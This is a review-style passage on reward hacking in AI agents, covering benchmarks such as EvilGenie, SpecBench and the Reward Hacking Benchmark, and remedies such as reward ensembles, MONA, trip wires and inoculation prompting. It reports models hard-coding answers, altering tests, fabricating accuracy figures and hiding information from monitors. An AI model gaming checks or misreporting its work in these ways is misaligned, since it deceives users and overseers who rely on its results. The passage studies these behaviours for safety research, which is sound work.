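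That square root accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak reward when the preference labels had no noise, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the law by training a policy or with human preferences.

The proof also assumes that the agent's only information about the quality of an answer comes from the comparisons. Marklund and colleagues' theorem on catastrophe similarly limits the agent to the information in its proxy. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it receives any comparisons, so a stronger model might do better than this limit allows.

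### From simulations to coding agents

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, produced the same rise and fall by training a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using tests with three known holes. One hole let the model submit an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. If capability means training time against a fixed, exploitable reward, this result is close to what the 2016 paper predicted.

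Most recent studies instead test finished models from different developers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files they could read and edit. An agent could hack by copying expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests rejected valid answers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers much more often on these problems (four of the nine) than on the other problems (0.7 percent).

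Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models, measuring capability by the share of problems each one solved. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, hacking fell as capability rose. Across all developers, hacking showed no significant trend over time. Part of the fall may result from how capability was measured, since cheating gains little once a model has solved a problem. Gabor and colleagues note that they cannot rule out that hacking has merely moved to harder tasks, because they tested a fixed set of problems.

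The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on how it is defined. On the sound problems, Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers in 2.1 percent of its submissions. Another 20.7 percent were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that returns 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. They class these as misaligned but not as reward hacking. Counting them would raise the model's rate to 22.8 percent.

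### Gaming or unfinished work?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured hacking on much larger jobs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can see one set of tests, which check features separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, as real users would need them. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

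Nearly every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, did better on the hidden tests, so the gaps between their visible and hidden scores were smaller. At the 90th percentile, among the worst runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though code size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

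In a clear case of gaming, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected only for the visible score, so it kept the lookup table regardless of the model's own inclinations.

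But such exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate reward hacking. When they added visible tests of combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores on a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent had been able to do the work but lacked a reason to. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

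The gap therefore measures both gaming and unfinished work, probably more unfinished work than gaming. Running the agent without visible tests would help separate the two. If it wrote much the same program, it had not been gaming the tests. Until someone makes that comparison, the smaller gaps found in stronger models are better evidence of engineering skill than of less inclination to cheat.

### Models of similar skill that behave differently

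The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by Thaman (2026) counts specific acts, such as reading files meant for the grader, altering a test or inventing an intermediate result. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly. In one task, the agent had to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

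DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the setup in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Thaman calls this strong evidence only of an association, because the models' later training differed in more than one respect. Their success rates were only about three points apart, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

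| Model | Task success (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeed about equally often, but o3 exploited about one task in eight and Opus 4.5 exploited none. The last column shows results on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same exploits but needed more honest work, with the typical honest solution taking 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited more on the harder versions, although the individual increases for models that started near zero are too small to be statistically reliable.

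METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found similar behaviour in 2025. Gabor and colleagues report that METR counted hacks in 18 of 789 runs of GPT-5, or 2.3 percent, which is more than three times the rate Gabor and colleagues found in their own test on sound problems. They suggest the rate may be higher because METR's tasks were more complex. Thaman notes that METR had also reported reward hacking by o3, and METR's preliminary evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found something resembling it. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post that used one test adapted from METR's, found that o3 hacked by far the most, often even when told not to. Claude 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 hacked less than Claude 3.7.

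The Claude results are hard to reconcile with any steady effect of capability. Three separate tests, including EvilGenie, found more hacking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in later, stronger Claude models. In two of these tests, the weaker Claude 3.5 also hacked less than 3.7.

### Does understanding the goal prevent hacking?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models had smaller gaps because they are better at inferring what the tests and the specification are meant to achieve. If so, greater capability works partly against the 2016 prediction, because an agent that understands its designer's intent will less often go wrong by misreading the task. This explanation suits the databases whose parts did not fit together, where a better understanding of the finished product would have helped.

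It works less well for deliberate exploits. Beigi and colleagues had their model assess a fixed set of hacked programs repeatedly during training. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82 percent of them as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14 percent as correct and identified 74 percent as wrong. The model hacked more and more over the same period, even though it had become better at recognising hacks.

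The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol similarly raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway in cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Understanding what the designer wants prevents hacking only if the model acts on that understanding, and training on a flawed reward can teach it not to.

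### Why the results differ

These studies use "capability" for different things. In Pan and colleagues' main experiments it is network size, in Beigi and colleagues' it is training time, and in SpecBench it is an exam score. Longer training against a flawed reward gives an agent more chances to find a hack and have it reinforced. A higher exam score may come from better initial training, which also improves honest work. There is no reason to expect these kinds of capability to affect hacking in the same direction.

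Comparisons between finished models also reflect both capability and what developers did to reduce hacking. A company that finds its model cheating can train against it before release, and the next model may then be more capable and hack less. A model with a low hacking rate may still be able to hack. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03. After they restored the flawed tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 training steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

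Task difficulty may matter most. Suppose an agent never cheats on tasks it can solve honestly and cheats on a fifth of the rest. A weak agent that can solve 40 percent of a benchmark will cheat on 12 percent of it. A strong agent that can solve 90 percent will cheat on only 2 percent, although it is just as likely to cheat when stuck. If its users then give it harder work, of which it can solve 40 percent, its rate returns to 12 percent. The results on Thaman's harder tasks and EvilGenie's ambiguous problems fit this account. Because people tend to give stronger models harder jobs, these models can cheat less on a fixed benchmark but just as often in actual use.

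The rates also leave out undetected hacks. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. The Decoder reports that AISI also warns that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because stronger models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

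## The ten remedies the paper proposed and what became of them

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of reward hacking with ten possible remedies, most described in only a few sentences. They expected a full solution to be very difficult, but thought these ideas could reduce the problem and that researchers might scale them up or combine them. For two of the ten, they explicitly assumed that a stronger agent makes the problem worse.

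### Making the reward harder to fool

*Adversarial reward functions* would replace a fixed reward function with a second agent, which looks for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person would label as bad. This could expose loopholes that no designer had foreseen, including those that come from Goodhart's law. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" admits that the second agent would have to be more powerful than the first, "in a somewhat subtle sense". The second agent would therefore have to improve as the first one does.

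*Multiple rewards* would combine several measures of the same goal, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. An agent that fools one sensor or exploits one bad proxy would gain less. This fails if a single bad behaviour fools all the measures.

*Counterexample resistance* is meant for rewards that a neural network has to learn. Designers would train the network on inputs chosen to mislead it, or have it estimate its own uncertainty. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says this could solve only part of the problem, because misleading inputs are only one kind of reward hacking.

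With *reward pretraining*, designers would train the reward function before the agent starts acting and then freeze it. The agent could no longer influence what the reward function learns, which would help with feedback loops and some kinds of tampering. But freezing the reward function also prevents further training from correcting its mistakes, and the authors warn that this may create new vulnerabilities.

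### Learning the reward from people

Six months later, OpenAI added three suggestions in its post on the boat race. An agent could imitate human demonstrations, and since nearly everyone tries to finish the race, it would too. People could also judge the agent's attempts or share control with it, and a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward, which would probably favour finishing. OpenAI warned that this inference could go wrong. If leaving the road brings only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent might conclude that it hardly matters where the stakes are much higher.

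Human feedback soon had a large test. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. (Amodei was one of the authors.) A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and assuming that

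probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability is one half if the totals are equal, and about 88 percent if clip 1's total is 2 higher. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted reward, and the next comparisons use clips of its latest behaviour.

With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip.

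The method also produced a new reward hack. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, the hand moved between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The cleaning robot had a similar problem with partially observed goals, but in this case the person giving the reward had the limited view.

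Christiano and colleagues also, in effect, tested reward pretraining. They trained the reward predictor only on comparisons from the start of training and did not update it as the agent changed. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, which supports the 2016 paper's warning about frozen rewards. Work on language models still often used a fixed reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation.

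### Several reward models instead of one

Later papers took up the idea of multiple rewards. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward predictors, usually three. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) then tested ensembles, or groups, of five reward models on a language model.

Suppose five reward models each give an honest answer a score of 5, while one of them gives a padded, useless answer 9 and the other four give it about 3. A language model trained only on the scores of the model that gave the 9 would learn to pad its answers. Across all five models, the padded answer has an average of about 4.2 and a lowest score of about 3, so the honest answer scores higher on both measures. But if one model wrongly gave the padded answer 20, that answer would have the higher average, while the honest answer would still have the higher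 lowest score. Coste and colleagues therefore tested using the lowest score, and also an average with a penalty for disagreement among the models.

They found no overoptimisation with either method when they generated up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy removed it. With a single reward model, removing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance. As in Gao and colleagues' work, they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

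In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles, using reward models trained mostly on human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting point and sample of training text, then made five reward models from each. All 25 did about equally well on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models picked different answers more than half the time. Ensembles of reward models built on different language models worked better than ensembles built on a single one, probably because their members' errors overlapped less.

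Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Summaries became too short when models were rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when they were rewarded for general quality. The reward models had all learned the same wrong preferences, so combining their scores could not correct them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. If the reward models' errors cancel out on average, a larger ensemble brings the trained policy closer to the one the true reward would produce. If they share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had anticipated this weakness in 2016.

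Adversarial reward functions and counterexample resistance have less distinct successors. Both depend on finding and correcting cases where the reward is wrong, which continued human feedback also does. The robot hand example shows the limits of a checker that the agent can fool. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when evaluators and agents adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

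### Changing what the agent knows or pursues

*Model lookahead* is a defence against wireheading for agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Designers would reward the plan instead of the state it leads to. They can no longer penalise an agent once it has replaced its reward function, but they can penalise it for planning to do so. The only weakness "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions is that this would work only in some setups.

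*Adversarial blinding* would keep an agent from learning certain facts, especially how its reward is generated, which would make the reward harder to hack. The paper does not discuss how this might fail. *Variable indifference* would let the agent know such facts but give it no reason to influence them. For example, an agent could maximise reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. The paper warns that designers might protect the wrong variable, such as a sensor reading instead of the thing it measures.

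A training method from Google DeepMind resembles lookahead and also has something in common with indifference. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from a distinction between hacks that take a single step and hacks in which an early step prepares a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the second kind because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

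value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the last term with an overseer's forecast:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If a strange early action leads to success later for reasons the overseer did not foresee, that success does not reinforce the action.

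Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it earned high reward even though its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but wrote better programs. In another setting, a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

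The third setting involved loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

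This is also the closest these experiments come to adversarial blinding, which otherwise has no clear successor. The first step was meant to keep the nationality from the second, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. This did not work when the same model wrote and read the message. The penalty seems to have mattered little, since the model still hid the nationality in one run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

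The overseer's forecast must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a frozen copy of the agent would get, the loan hack returned, because the frozen copy also picked up on the tone. Lookahead would have the same problem if it rewarded predicted scores, since an accurate prediction would include any gain from the hack.

MONA does not require an overseer who can recognise the hack, so the overseer does not have to keep getting stronger. At each step the agent disregards its later rewards, though it may still gain by misleading the person who approves the step. MONA also cannot prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers. It would probably also rule out brilliant moves that no person understands, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's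 systems and would try closer monitoring first.

### Limiting and detecting the damage

*Careful engineering* means testing parts of the system, proving mathematically that they work, and isolating the agent from its reward signal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that this will not catch every bug. *Reward capping* sets a maximum reward, which removes the attraction of strategies that are unlikely to succeed but have enormous payoffs. It does not stop the cleaning robot from covering its camera. If sweeping earns 8 and covering the camera earns 10, a cap of 8 makes the two equally attractive, so the robot still has no reason to prefer sweeping. According to the paper, designers may also have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step.

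Both practices are so common that it is hard to say which later uses descend from the paper. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, limited the reward at each step in their Atari games, but they did so to avoid problems with rewards of very different sizes.

*Trip wires* are weaknesses that designers plant deliberately and monitor. If the agent exploits one, the system alerts the designers and stops the agent immediately. The authors say this would not solve reward hacking, though it might reduce the risk or help with diagnosis. This is the second remedy for which they assume that capability makes things worse, because a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire, avoid it, and do harm in less obvious ways.

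*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) turned the idea into a way to measure reward hacking. The researchers gave language models 21 text games and access to a set of files. Some files held the solution to a puzzle, and others contained game code with a useful bug, such as a version of the Tower of Hanoi that let players put a large disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Because the researchers had planted every exploit, software could record each use without a person or another model judging it.

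Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 percent of runs included at least one planted hack. Rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate tests of five models on three puzzles, most hacked more as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them. When three models played Wordle repeatedly and remembered earlier games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had expected that an agent that found an easy source of reward would keep using it.

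A low rate is hard to interpret, however. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28 percent of the runs that contained one. It may have considered reading the solution cheating, not looked for the file, or suspected a trap. A high rate can also mislead, because a model might open a file out of curiosity, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. So far they have used the planted hacks only for measurement, and they leave training with them to future work.

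Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner misses it. According to Google's October 2026 safety report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made them less visible but did not show that they were rarer.

### A remedy that was not on the list

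The paper's remedies are meant to remove hacks, make them less rewarding, or catch them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed another approach, meant to limit what a model learns from the hacks that still get through. They did this work in a research programme run by Anthropic.

A model trained on programs that cheat on their tests will learn to cheat. With inoculation prompting, a company adds an instruction to cheat to each training prompt, such as telling the model to hard-code the answers, and leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues found that models trained this way cheated less and still learned to program. They got similar results in three other settings. In one, the user's guess at the answer to a maths problem was always right in the training data, which could teach a model to agree with wrong guesses too.

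Their explanation is that a model that already cheats when asked to does not have to change much to fit the training data, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when nobody has asked. Consistent with this, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, and irrelevant instructions had much less effect.

The developer has to know which behaviour to ask for, so the method offers little protection against a hack nobody has thought of. In some cases it also made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened the benefit. Wichers and colleagues tested it only on models that learned by imitating examples, not on agents that discover hacks through reinforcement learning. However, they cite a study from about the same time, by Azarbal and colleagues, in which the method also reduced reward hacking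 during reinforcement learning.
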